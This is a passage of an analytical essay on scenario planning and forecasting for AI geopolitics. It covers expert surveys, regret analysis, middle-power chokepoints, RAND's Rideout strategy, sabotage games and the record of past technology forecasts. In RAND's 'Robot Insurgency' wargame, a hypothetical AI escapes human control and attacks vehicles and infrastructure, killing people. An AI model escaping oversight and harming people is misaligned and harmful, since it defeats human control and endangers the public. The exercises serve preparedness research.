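Wack's team at Shell did not assign probabilities to its scenarios, and many planners still refuse to. Tetlock and Scoblic (2021) explain in *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?* that these planners see so many possible futures that they think people can judge only whether each is plausible. Bishop writes in *Baseline Analysis* that policymakers like single predictions for their simplicity, so a planner who offers one encourages a bad habit.

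Some intelligence analysts object that stating probabilities as numbers gives a false impression of precision. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence, asked what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction". In 2007 the US National Intelligence Council said that precise numbers "would imply more rigor than we intend".

Assigning probabilities to scenarios may also draw attention to a single future. The middle one of Shell's three scenarios drew attention in this way even without a probability. A minister who sees three scenarios marked 55%, 25% and 20% may prepare only for the first, and would then have a 45% chance of being unprepared.

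Advocates of probabilities reply that governments cannot prepare equally for everything. Scoblic and Tetlock argue in *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020) for combining scenarios with probabilistic forecasts. Policymakers could then decide which preparations to make first, as Axios explains in *A new science of prediction* (2020).

Vague words can also mislead. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that Cuban exiles would topple Fidel Castro at about 30%. They told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean that the odds were good. Jeffrey Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) tell this story in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* and then test whether exact numbers contain useful information. They replaced the numbers in 888,328 forecasts from the same tournament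 with broader categories, like those that intelligence agencies use for words such as "likely". Accuracy consistently fell, so the difference between 60% and 70% was informative, at least on average and over short periods.

It may mean much less for AI competition in 2035. Tetlock said in a class recorded by Edge (2015) that hardly anyone in earlier tournaments could do much better than chance on questions about events five years ahead. Rare events are also hard to forecast. *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events* reviewed methods including expert judgement, statistics and prediction markets, found fundamental weaknesses in all of them, and concluded that scenario planning is problematic too.

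The health ministry often needs only a rough estimate of the chance of a cut-off. In the previous section, the American contract scored 9 with access and 1 after a cut-off, and the downloaded model scored 6 either way. If p is the chance of a cut-off, the two options are equally good when 9(1 − p) + p = 6, which gives p = 37.5%. The ministry needs to know only whether the chance is above or below that figure. Even if it refuses to estimate the chance, signing the contract is a bet that a cut-off is less likely than 37.5%.

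The five-step story shows how the conjunction error can affect this choice. A ministry that mistook the story's 17% for the total chance of a cut-off would sign the contract with confidence. The actual total is 32%, which still favours the contract, but only narrowly. If the chance of a cut-off by other routes were 30% instead of 20%, the total would be about 40% and the downloaded model would be the better choice. The ministry would therefore learn more by studying those other routes than by refining the story.

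Planners can reduce false precision by giving ranges. In three studies with mock intelligence reports, described in *The effects of presenting imprecise probabilities in intelligence forecasts*, Dieckmann, Mauro and Slovic found that a report's story seemed to sway readers less when the report gave a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Planners can also attach probabilities to specific events instead of whole stories. In *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman, who work at RAND and the forecasting company Metaculus, propose what they call an exploratory approach, which breaks each scenario into its causes and the signs that it is happening. Planners then ask a crowd of forecasters about those signs and revise the scenarios as the answers come in.

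### A survey of 350 experts

The Council on Foreign Relations survey, published in July 2026, shows what numbers can add to a set of scenarios and how they can mislead. The Council asked more than 350 foreign policy experts to rate, on sliders from 0 to 100, how concentrated the ability to build frontier AI would be in 2035 and how coherent AI governance would be. At one end of the first scale, only two or three actors can build frontier models, and at the other, dozens of states and other groups can.

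The two questions form a grid of four worlds. The Council reported that 46% of respondents expected concentration and 54% diffusion, and that more than 80% expected fragmented governance. The table shows what those totals imply about the share of respondents in each world.

| | Fragmented governance | Coherent governance |
|---|---|---|
| **Two or three actors can build frontier AI** | 26–46% | Under 20% |
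| **Dozens of actors can build frontier AI** | 34–54% | Under 20% |

Fewer than one in five respondents expected coherent governance, but a reader who saw only the four equally detailed scenario descriptions would not know this. Governments may still want to study the scenarios that fewer respondents expected, especially if they hope to bring one about.

An average works well for governance. The mean score was 32 and the median 29, and many of the answers were close to these figures. It works badly for the ability to build frontier AI, because the answers formed two clusters and only 10% of respondents chose a score between 40 and 60. Suppose 41% of them had answered 20, 10% had answered 50 and 49% had answered 80. The mean would be

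0.41 × 20 + 0.10 × 50 + 0.49 × 80 ≈ 52.

The median would be 50, so it would not show the problem either. Both figures correspond to a world in which perhaps ten actors can build frontier AI, which nine respondents in ten did not expect. A middle power that planned for this world might prepare badly for both of the likelier ones. If only two or three actors can build frontier AI, the middle power needs something to bargain with to keep its access. If dozens can, it can get access easily but has to defend itself against many more possible attackers.

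In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, the Council on Foreign Relations attributes the split to disagreement among respondents about how AI will develop. It says one group probably expects scaling laws to hold, which would keep frontier models too expensive for most developers, while the other expects new algorithms, chips or other breakthroughs to make them smaller and cheaper. If so, the average hides the question planners most need to investigate, which is whether frontier models will stay too expensive for most developers.

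The Council also suggests that respondents may have understood diffusion differently. For example, they might disagree about whether an open-weight model four months behind the leader counts as frontier AI. If so, part of the split is a disagreement about definitions, which a more precise question could remove.

The scores and shares are not probabilities. Someone who answered 80 was describing how widely the ability would spread, not giving an 80% chance that it would spread. Similarly, the fact that 54% of respondents expected diffusion doesn't mean that diffusion has a 54% chance, because respondents could choose a side without being sure of it. The Council reports that they were very modest about their ability to predict 2035. To find out how likely respondents thought each of the four worlds was, the Council would have had to ask them to divide 100% among the four.

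## Robustness: choosing policies that work in several futures

A company or government without reliable probabilities for the 2030s can look for a *robust policy*, which does acceptably well in many futures, though it may not be the best in any of them. Planners often compare policies by their *regret*, which is how much worse a policy does in a given future than the best choice for that future. Shell's planners made a similar comparison when they used "phantom" scenarios to show managers the cost of preparing for an oil crisis too early.

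### Regret in the choice of an AI supplier

Suppose a European engineering company must choose its AI for the next five years. It can sign with one American supplier, run open-weight models on its own servers, or do some of both. It scores each option out of ten (the scores here are invented) in the four worlds defined by Winter-Levy's two questions, how fast AI progresses and how large the frontier gap is.

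| Option | Fast progress, large gap | Fast progress, small gap | Slow progress, large gap | Slow progress, small gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One American supplier | 1 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| Self-hosted open models | 3 | 8 | 3 | 9 |
| A mix | 3 | 7 | 6 | 8 |

If progress is fast and the gap is large, Washington restricts foreign access, which makes the American contract nearly worthless, and open models are too weak to keep the company level with American competitors. If progress is slow and the gap is large, the American model is much better than any open one, and Washington has less reason to withhold it. If the gap is small, open models do nearly the same work for less money.

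To find the regrets, the company subtracts each score from the highest score in the same column.

| Option | Fast, large | Fast, small | Slow, large | Slow, small | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One American supplier | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Self-hosted open models | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| A mix | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The mix wins on this test, known as minimax regret, because it never costs the company more than 2 points. But the test ignores probabilities. Let p be the chance of slow progress with a large gap, and suppose the other three futures share the rest equally. The average scores are then:

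- One American supplier: 8p + 14(1 − p)/3
- Self-hosted open models: 3p + 20(1 − p)/3
- A mix: 6p + 18(1 − p)/3 = 6

Open models have the highest average if p is below about 18%, the mix if it is between 18% and 40%, and the single supplier if it is above 40%. At 50%, the single supplier averages 6.3, 0.3 points more than the mix. A company that doubts its estimate of p therefore gives up little by choosing the mix.

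Adding an option nobody would choose can also change which option minimax regret selects. Suppose the American supplier offers an exclusive contract that scores 10 in the future with slow progress and a large gap, and 0 in the other three. The best score in that future rises from 8 to 10, which raises the largest regret of the mix from 2 to 4. The ordinary American contract still has a largest regret of 3, so it replaces the mix as the selected option, even though the exclusive contract is itself a bad choice with a largest regret of 9. Planners should check whether their decision stays the same when they delete the options they would never take.

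### Assumption-based planning

While regret helps people choose between plans, assumption-based planning helps them find out what could break a plan they already have. Dewar (1993) described the method for the US Army in *Assumption-based planning*, soon after the Soviet Union collapsed. RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) traces many unwelcome surprises to assumptions that an organisation's leaders had "forgotten" they were making. A company that built its products on Fable 5 in early June 2026 was assuming, even if nobody had written it down, that the US government would let foreigners use Fable 5.

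The method has five steps, which Dewar's book *Assumption-Based Planning* sets out:

1. List the assumptions in the plan.
2. Pick out those that are both *load-bearing*, meaning that the plan would need major changes if they failed, and *vulnerable*, meaning that a plausible event could make them fail during the life of the plan.
3. Choose *signposts*, which are observable events that show an assumption failing or one future becoming more likely.
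4. Take *shaping actions*, which help to keep an assumption true.
5. Take *hedging actions*, which prepare for its failure.

The table applies these steps to the engineering company's plan to sign with one American supplier.

| Assumption | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington will let the company use the supplier's best model. | Congress extends export law to the remote use of models. | Lobby for guaranteed access with other European customers. | Keep an open-weight model running on a few of the company's own servers. |
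| The supplier will stay in business. | It misses a debt payment. | One customer can do very little. | Store data in a form that another supplier can use. |
| Open models will remain much worse. | One passes the company's own tests. | None is needed, since the failure would be good news. | Negotiate the right to leave the contract early. |

The plan also assumes that engineers will still need to read technical drawings in 2031. The plan would have to change if this assumption failed, but that is unlikely, so it doesn't need a signpost to warn planners.

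A signpost is useful only if it comes early enough to act on. Anthropic switched off its models within hours of the June order. For a company that needs six months to move its work to its own servers, the order comes far too late as a warning, so the company has to watch for changes in the law or in how Washington treats other models.

A signpost must also be much more common in one future than in the others. The health ministry in earlier examples put the chance of an American cut-off at 32% and would switch to a downloaded model above 37.5%. Suppose that a certain kind of bill passes in 80% of the futures with a cut-off and in 20% of those without one. If the bill passes, the chance of a cut-off becomes

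(0.80 × 0.32) / (0.80 × 0.32 + 0.20 × 0.68) ≈ 65%,

and the ministry should switch. But if such a bill also passes in 70% of the futures without a cut-off, its passage raises the chance only to 35%. The ministry would then make the same choice as before, so watching the bill would be a waste of time.

Dewar's book explains that the method is driven by the need to confront uncertainty honestly, not by how likely a plan is to succeed. The method is therefore good at finding weak points, but it doesn't determine how much to spend on each. A company that hedged against every vulnerable assumption could easily spend more than it would lose if one failed.

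### Robust decision making

Robust decision making uses computers to search for the conditions in which a policy fails. Its developers built it for problems where experts cannot agree on probabilities or even on how the system works. RAND's *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, which applied it to global environmental sustainability, recommends testing strategies against large ensembles of scenarios and adapting them as events unfold. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes a cycle in which planners define the decision, run the policy through many cases, find the clusters of cases where it does badly, and weigh the trade-offs. If no option is good enough, they design a better one and repeat the cycle.

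In a small invented example, the engineering company is considering open models. It varies the frontier gap from 0 to 24 months and the total time without access to American models from 0 to 8 months, both in whole months, which gives 25 × 9 = 225 futures. The American contract and open models each start at 9 points. The contract loses one point for each month without access, and open models lose one for every three months of gap. The company counts choosing open models as a failure if they score more than 3 points below the American contract.

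Open models fail in 45 of the 225 futures. The planners now look for a simple description of those 45:

- A gap of at least 10 months with at most 4 months without access covers 75 futures. These include all 45 failures, but also 30 futures in which open models do acceptably well.
- A gap of at least 16 months with at most 2 months without access covers 27 futures. Open models fail in all of them, but the description misses 18 other failures.

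The first description is better for a warning system, and the second is better for explaining the danger to a busy board. Either is more useful to the company than a single average. The company could adopt open models now and sign an American contract if the gap approaches ten months and access looks secure.

Open models failed in 45 of 225 futures, but this does not mean they have a 20% chance of failure. The planners chose the range of futures, and the computer counted each one equally. Had they considered gaps of up to 12 months instead of 24, open models would have failed in only 3 of 117 futures, or under 3%. The model could also be wrong. Engineers can check a reservoir model against decades of rainfall data, but nobody has comparable data on how governments restrict AI.

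### When other people respond

These examples assume that the company's choice affects no one else, but American suppliers would notice if many of their customers hedged. Suppose they charge those customers more when the gap is large, because customers need them most then, and this lowers the mix's score by 2 points in both large-gap futures. The mix's scores become 1, 7, 4 and 8, and its largest regret rises from 2 to 4. The single American supplier, with a largest regret of 3, becomes the best choice. Any penalty above one point has the same effect. The mix looked robust partly because the supplier's prices were fixed in the table.

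Governments have this problem too, and their rivals can do more than raise prices.

### Supply-chain leverage for middle powers

Winter-Levy and his co-authors argue that controlling a chokepoint, a step in the AI supply chain that others cannot easily replace, is "valuable in almost every technological future". They think it is most valuable in futures where AI most threatens a middle power's economy and political standing. If Washington restricts access to the best American models, a country that controls a chokepoint has something to trade for access. If access stays open, the chokepoint still earns export revenue.

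Winter-Levy and his co-authors argue for early bets with two examples: Taiwan's investment in semiconductors in the early 1980s and China's investment in electric-vehicle infrastructure in the 2010s. Both paid off well, but the examples were chosen after the results were known. Shell made an early bet in 1973, when it bought half of a nuclear reactor company, and lost. To judge how often such bets succeed, one would also have to count the countries that backed an industry and got little for it.

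The cost of building leverage depends on what a country already has. The Netherlands has ASML, whose machines chip makers cannot get elsewhere, so it mainly has to keep ASML ahead. A country without a chokepoint like this might spend billions over ten years and find that a competitor makes the same component. So leverage can be useful in almost every future but cost more than it is worth in most of them. If progress is slow and the gap is small, good models are cheap and nobody needs to bargain for them, so the investment must pay for itself through exports.

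Chokepoints are hardest to use in the future where they should matter most, one with fast progress and a large gap. Washington could then cut off a model within hours. If the Dutch government responded by stopping exports of ASML's machines, chip factories could keep using the ones they have until they needed spare parts or servicing. Washington could also retaliate against ASML, which makes the light sources for its most advanced machines in San Diego. Dependence on America goes beyond AI, and a government may hesitate to threaten a country that defends it. Gideon Rachman (*The trouble with the middle powers project*, The Straits Times, 2026) thinks smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this dependence worse.

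Using a chokepoint can destroy it. In *Chokepoints Cut Both Ways*, Marks is optimistic about middle powers because no state can control every chokepoint and both superpowers rely on some they do not control. But he also observes that American pressure on supply chains may be driving middle powers to escape that pressure. Likewise, if Europe withheld a component, American companies would have a strong reason to develop a substitute, so Europe could probably make the threat effectively only once or twice.

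In *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, the economist Cristina Caffarra (2026) attacks Anton Leicht's proposal that European manufacturers combine their data and expertise with American models. Leicht argues that Europe could hold American companies to this bargain because they need European sites for data centres and want a share of the growth in industrial AI. Caffarra replies that whoever controls the models and the computing power will take most of the profit, and that Europe would only be moving its dependency "from the cloud into the factory". She wants Europe to build its own AI technology at every level.

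Her objection is strong against offering land for data centres, because American companies can build in other countries and can switch off their models wherever the servers are. It is weaker against ASML, which those companies cannot replace. Her alternative is also expensive, and Europe would still have to buy most of the chips from Nvidia.

### The AGI Rideout strategy

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a strategy for the United States that is meant to work however AGI develops. They worry about an all-out race in which each side believes the first country to build AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Their strategy is to make America's AI industry more resilient and to develop ways of countering new AI-enabled weapons quickly, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

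During the Cold War, neither superpower could expect to win by striking first once both had missiles, such as those on submarines, that would survive a surprise attack. Similarly, if the United States could lose several data centres and keep its AI industry running, China would have less to gain by attacking them.

This is nearly the reverse of mutual assured AI malfunction, a proposal by Eric Schmidt, Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang under which great powers threaten sabotage to deter each other from rushing to build superintelligence. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay from RAND's AGI centre, also rejects threats of preventive attack and prefers restraint, assurance and resilience. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) makes the related argument that resilience and risk management should be at the core of national AI strategy.

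Rideout's cost is unclear. An anonymous blog post, *ANALYTICAL EVALUATION REPORT* (2026), says that Frelinger and Mueller call it "relatively low-cost", and objects that protected sites, spare capacity and new agencies would require major spending. A rough calculation supports the objection. At Epoch's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, a reserve equal to a tenth of the 20 to 30 GW that American AI data centres will need by late 2027 would cost about $76 billion to $114 billion. The government could spend less by protecting only the most important sites, and even $100 billion might be cheap compared with a war. But companies would have to leave valuable chips idle during a race, and they would probably expect the government to pay.

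Rideout works well in many futures. If AGI never arrives, the data centres are still safer from ordinary cyberattacks. If it arrives and others can copy it within months, the United States has avoided a reckless race for a brief lead. The strategy fails if the first AGI improves itself so quickly that its owner gains a decisive advantage within weeks. The country in second place would still have its data centres, but they would no longer be enough to compete. Supporters of Rideout most need to persuade people who favour an all-out race, but those people usually have this future in mind and so are the least likely to be convinced.

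China's response could also undermine a resilience programme, because Beijing might see protected data centres as preparation for a conflict. During the Cold War, each superpower feared that missile defences would let the other attack without retaliation, so in 1972 they agreed to limit them. A resilience programme would reassure China more if China could see what it included and could protect its own data centres too.

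### Root's game of sabotage

Game theory can show how two rivals' choices depend on each other. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a one-round prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Economic growth is highest if both cooperate, but each country does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does. Both therefore choose sabotage and end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The table illustrates this game with invented payoffs, listing America's first.

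| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **America cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **America sabotages** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

America does better by sabotaging, whether China cooperates (4 rather than 3) or sabotages (1 rather than 0). China faces the same choice, so both sabotage and get 1 each.

Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated rounds, and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, each of which makes the competition worse. The result for repeated rounds is surprising, because repetition often makes cooperation easier by letting players punish cheating later. With the payoffs above, a country that sabotages gains 1 point now but loses 2 in every later round if the other stops cooperating for good. Cooperation can therefore last if both sides value the next round at least a third as much as the present one. But a government that expects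 a breakthrough to decide the contest soon has little reason to care about later rounds.

Root finds that cooperation against proliferation could become possible only in his last extension, which adds growing risks that both countries share, such as misuse of AI, loss of control over it, or its spread to other groups. In the example, suppose each country's sabotage creates a danger that lowers both countries' payoffs by r points. America then gets 4 − r by sabotaging a cooperative China. If r is above 1, this is less than the 3 it would get by cooperating. If China sabotages, America gets 1 − 2r from sabotage and −r from cooperation, so cooperation is again better if r is above 1. Past that point, both countries should cooperate out of self-interest, provided their leaders recognise the danger.

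In the same example, if Rideout's protected data centres reduced the gain from sabotaging a cooperative rival from 4 to 2.5, each side would do better by cooperating, as long as it expected the other to cooperate. But if only American data centres were protected, America would still get 4 by sabotaging China's. Beijing would know this and would have little reason to trust an American promise of restraint.

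Root's first result follows from how he ranks the outcomes, and another analyst might rank them differently. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, an earlier RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, also treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, but the two models share a starting point, so they only weakly confirm each other. A model with only two countries also leaves out companies that could refuse to take part and allies that could object. Leaders who doubt that AGI would bring a lasting advantage would see less to gain from sabotage.

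### RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises

RAND has put that last question to officials and analysts in a series of crisis exercises. Each lasts two hours and has ten to sixteen players, who need no preparation. They usually play the committee of senior officials that advises the American president on national security, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. The players discuss a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future and recommend a response. In a second turn, the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and they advise the president again. Note-takers record the discussion, and RAND analysts look for the judgements on which the players based their advice.

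RAND's Girven early on counted 52 simulation sessions using nine scenarios, with about 13 players a session and more than 1,400 player-hours in total. He describes the aim as "not prediction but preparedness". RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now reports hundreds of simulations.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six sessions of a game in which players first learned that China was starting a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months, and later that an American company said it had already built AGI and wanted government support. Players who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured aggressive action, even if it meant bypassing normal government procedures. Those who worried more about AI safety were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with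 China. All the players had received the same briefing, so their advice differed largely because they judged the technology differently.

The four "Robot Insurgency" sessions, held in 2025, had 50 players in all. Seventeen were current or former American officials, seven of them senior, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, found that the players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had done it, they wanted to move quickly to pre-empt further Chinese action, for example around Taiwan. If terrorists had, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI had escaped human control, which turned out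 to be the case, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. These responses conflict, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China while working closely with it.

The players therefore looked for "no-regret" responses that would make sense whoever was to blame. They chose to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and plan how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) similarly recommends several "no-regret steps" as a start for American strategy. Some of the players' measures would be better called low-regret, because isolating a data centre that turns out to be clean could needlessly shut down a hospital's systems, and the players themselves wanted to know more about the side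 effects of emergency measures.

The largest set of sessions with a published report comprises ten sessions with 119 participants, using a scenario in which an AI-designed virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants gave top priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. They disagreed about whether it was more useful to restrict AI models or to focus on the people who might misuse them. Early warning would also help in a natural pandemic, so the case for it does not depend on who is right about AI.

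Exercises like these are good at uncovering problems that planners have missed. If one group in five would raise a certain problem, there is a 59% chance that at least one of four groups will raise it (1 − 0.8⁴), and an 89% chance with ten groups. The planners can then check whether the problem is real. If only one group discovered that nobody knows how to shut down a city's autonomous vehicles, the discovery would still be valuable.

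Such exercises are much less useful for measuring how common a reaction is. Players in the same room influence one another, so the Robot Insurgency exercise provides closer to four independent observations than 50. All four groups said that international cooperation, including with China, would be vital against an escaped AI. But even if only 47% of such groups would say this, all four would still do so about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). RAND also invited people partly for their interest in AI and made small changes to the scenario between sessions, so the groups were not a random sample of officials facing an identical crisis.

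The design also affects the findings. Smith and colleagues chose a scenario in which people lose control of AI, then recorded which capabilities the players wanted. Unsurprisingly, the players wanted ways to fight an escaped AI. The exercises show that officials would want such tools in that crisis, but not that the crisis is likely enough to justify paying for them. Because everyone plays an American official, the sessions also cannot show how Beijing would respond.

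In *Intelligence Rising*, a strategy game about AI futures, teams play rival governments and companies. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew on the experience of people who had run 43 games over four years. They found that AI races were destabilising, that international cooperation was crucial for avoiding catastrophe, and that the interests of companies and governments were hard to reconcile. These findings draw on more games than RAND has reported for any single scenario, but the game's rules help determine how dangerous a race is. A government could learn more by changing those rules and seeing whether the players still race.

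## Accuracy: the record of technology and geopolitical foresight

Planners can test a policy only against futures they have thought of, so it matters how often past forecasters and scenario writers thought of what later happened. Japan has surveyed experts about future technology since 1971 and scored the early answers. Other researchers have scored hundreds of forecasts made since the 1960s. Most of this work covers individual forecasts, because scenarios are much harder to score.

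### Three tests for a set of scenarios

A set of scenarios that covers every possibility cannot be wrong. If one scenario has fast AI progress and the other has slow progress, one of them is bound to come true. Suppose one team's scenarios cover 200 of the 256 combinations produced by the eight yes-or-no questions about AI competition, another team's cover 16, and both sets include the combination that occurs. The second team has done far better, because 16 combinations picked at random would include the right one only 6% of the time, compared with 78% for 200.

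Vague claims also make old forecasts hard to score. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, reviewed old forecasts for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and found few lessons in them. One forecast from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. A 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000 is much easier to score. Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, so readers usually can't tell whether someone who was right half the time had given each forecast a 50% chance, which would be good judgement, or a 90% chance, which would be overconfidence.

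Vanston, who chaired a forecasting consultancy, writes in *Better forecasts* that the best forecasts often fail to come true because decision-makers act to prevent the predicted outcome. A consultant could use the same argument to excuse any false alarm, so crediting a warning requires evidence that somebody acted on it and that the action changed the outcome.

With these difficulties in mind, a reader can put three questions to an old set of scenarios:

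- *Inclusion:* did a scenario describe what happened, closely enough to test the decisions that turned out to matter?
- *Exclusion:* did the planners rule out something that then happened?
- *Constraints:* did the limits they relied on last as long as they assumed?

A set of scenarios can do well on one question and badly on another. Shell's scenarios of January 1973 included a sudden oil shortage, but the highest oil price in them was little more than half the price that followed. They would have been more useful to a manager deciding whether to secure supplies than to one deciding whether an oil field was worth developing at $11 a barrel.

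### Why the hit rates differ

In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Albright asked eight judges to rate each forecast on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?". About 45% of the forecasts got an average rating of "Okay" or better. The judges gave high marks to the pervasive use of computers in business and very low ones to human hibernation.

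In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (2016), Muehlhauser argues that Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident. They listed 100 innovations and another 25 that they considered "less likely". They would have bet on the less likely ones at odds between five to one for and five to one against, which implies chances of 17% to 83%. Each of the 100 likelier innovations should therefore have had a chance above 83%, and at least 83 of them should have come true on average. Muehlhauser grants that the book is ambiguous, since Kahn and Wiener also denied that they were trying to predict the future.

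Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, marked 32 forecasts from the same book and found 12 of them (38%) right. Mullins was stricter about timing and required the event to happen within a margin of 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 had to come true between 1997 and 2003. *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book, forecast that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. Carbon dioxide reached that level around 2005, within the margin of 8.4 years. Forecasts of more than 20 years did as well (36% right) as ten-year ones (34%), which is less surprising because the margin grows with the length of the forecast.

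Mullins checked 435 forecasts from 16 reports and found that 152, or 35%, were right. Forecasts that extended numerical trends did best, at 48%, compared with 30% for those from scenarios and games and 16% for those from expert opinion. But the expert-opinion forecasts all came from two reports, nearly all from one published in 1964, and scenario writers produced more than half of the forecasts about the economy, the hardest subject to forecast. The forecasting method may therefore matter less than these figures suggest. A report with several conflicting scenarios will also contain many numbers that turn out wrong, even if it served its readers well.

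The Japanese surveys have a much higher success rate. About every five years, experts predict when particular developments will happen. They then see a summary of everyone's answers and may revise their own, a procedure called the Delphi method. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) reports that about 70% of the topics in the first five surveys had come true at least partly. The scorers did not check whether they had come true on time.

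The measured accuracy of the Delphi surveys depends greatly on whether topics that only partly came true are counted. In the Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011), scorers looking back after about 20 years judged that 28% of the first survey's topics had fully come true and another 36% had partly come true. For the fifth survey, the figures were 10% and 58%. The total rose from 64% to 68%, while the share that had fully come true fell by almost two thirds. The institute's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023) covered 1,596 topics, mostly from the sixth and seventh surveys, and again found that about 70% had come true at least partly.

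Measured accuracy also depends on which forecasts are scored. *The 5th Technology Forecast Survey*, by NISTEP, the Japanese institute that runs the surveys, describes the first scoring of the 1971 survey, which covered 530 of its 644 topics. The scorers apparently included topics that were not yet due only if they had already come true. Counting the other 114 topics as unrealised would lower the result from 64% to 53%, though that would unfairly treat topics not yet due as failures.

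Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, chose 81 forecasts for 2020 from five sources written between 1991 and 2000, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored how far each had come true, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average score was 0.76. The share of forecasts that were correct is 81% if a score of exactly 0.5 counts as correct, and 73% if it does not. Kott and Perconti also give a figure of 89%, which counts every forecast that pointed to a promising line of research.

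Their rules were generous. They left out vague claims, removed the forecasters' caveats, and counted a fully tested prototype or experimental use in any advanced country as a success. Their list also includes contradictory forecasts, such as that combat aircraft will carry lasers able to destroy other aircraft and that no laser weapons will be available on the ground or in the air. One forecast in such a pair will usually succeed whatever happens.

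The table shows how much the rules varied.

| Review | Forecasts | What counted as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations forecast in 1967 for 2000 | An average rating of "Okay" or better | About 45% |
| Yokoo | Topics from five Japanese surveys, 1971–1992 | It had happened at least partly, whatever the predicted date | About 70% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies forecast for 2020 | Average of scores from 0 to 1 | 76% |
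| Mullins | 435 forecasts of ten years or more on six subjects | It happened close to the predicted date | 35% |

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) helps explain the gap between the highest and lowest figures. It found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Under the timing rule Mullins used, 38–39% of the forecasts it examined of up to ten years succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones. The Japanese scorers judged experts' forecasts only on whether the event happened, which is easier to predict than when.

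A forecaster's accuracy score can vary widely with the marking rules. In *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, Luu gives the inventor Ray Kurzweil an accuracy of 7%, while Kurzweil judged 78% of his own predictions exactly right. A gap that large must come mostly from which predictions each man counted and how strictly he marked them.

Comparisons within a single review are more reliable, because the same judges apply the same rule. Kott and Perconti found that forecasts about sensing, computing and communication averaged 87%, against 65% for weapons, armour and vehicles. They report that Albright's judges rated about 80% of the computer and communication forecasts correct, but fewer than half in other fields. Fye and colleagues also found computer and robotics forecasts more accurate, and in Japan a high share of information technology forecasts were fully successful, while transport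 and energy forecasts did badly. Albright attributes the difference to computers already becoming steadily cheaper and more powerful in 1967, which gave forecasters a trend to extend. This supports projections of AI chip performance more than projections of how fast a country will build power lines. But some computing forecasts failed, such as Japanese experts' expectation that advances in verification would give the world large, error-free software by 2009.

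All these percentages leave out events that nobody forecast. Kott and Perconti consider such a miss as serious as a false prediction, since an army could correctly foresee 81 technologies and still lose a war because it missed one more. Yokoo gives the example of the sixth Japanese survey, in which experts expected scientists to clone livestock from ordinary body cells in 2015. Scientists announced that they had done this with Dolly the sheep in February 1997, just after the experts had answered. Because the survey reports the middle answer, it can hide the forecasts of the few people who expect a breakthrough. In the fourth and fifth surveys, about 30% of the unrealised topics failed because another technology replaced them.

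### American oil

Forecasts that rest on a physical limit ought to be among the safest. In 1956 M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell's American company, forecast when US oil production would peak. He assumed that output would rise and fall along a bell-shaped curve. One common form of the curve is

P = rQ(1 − Q/U),

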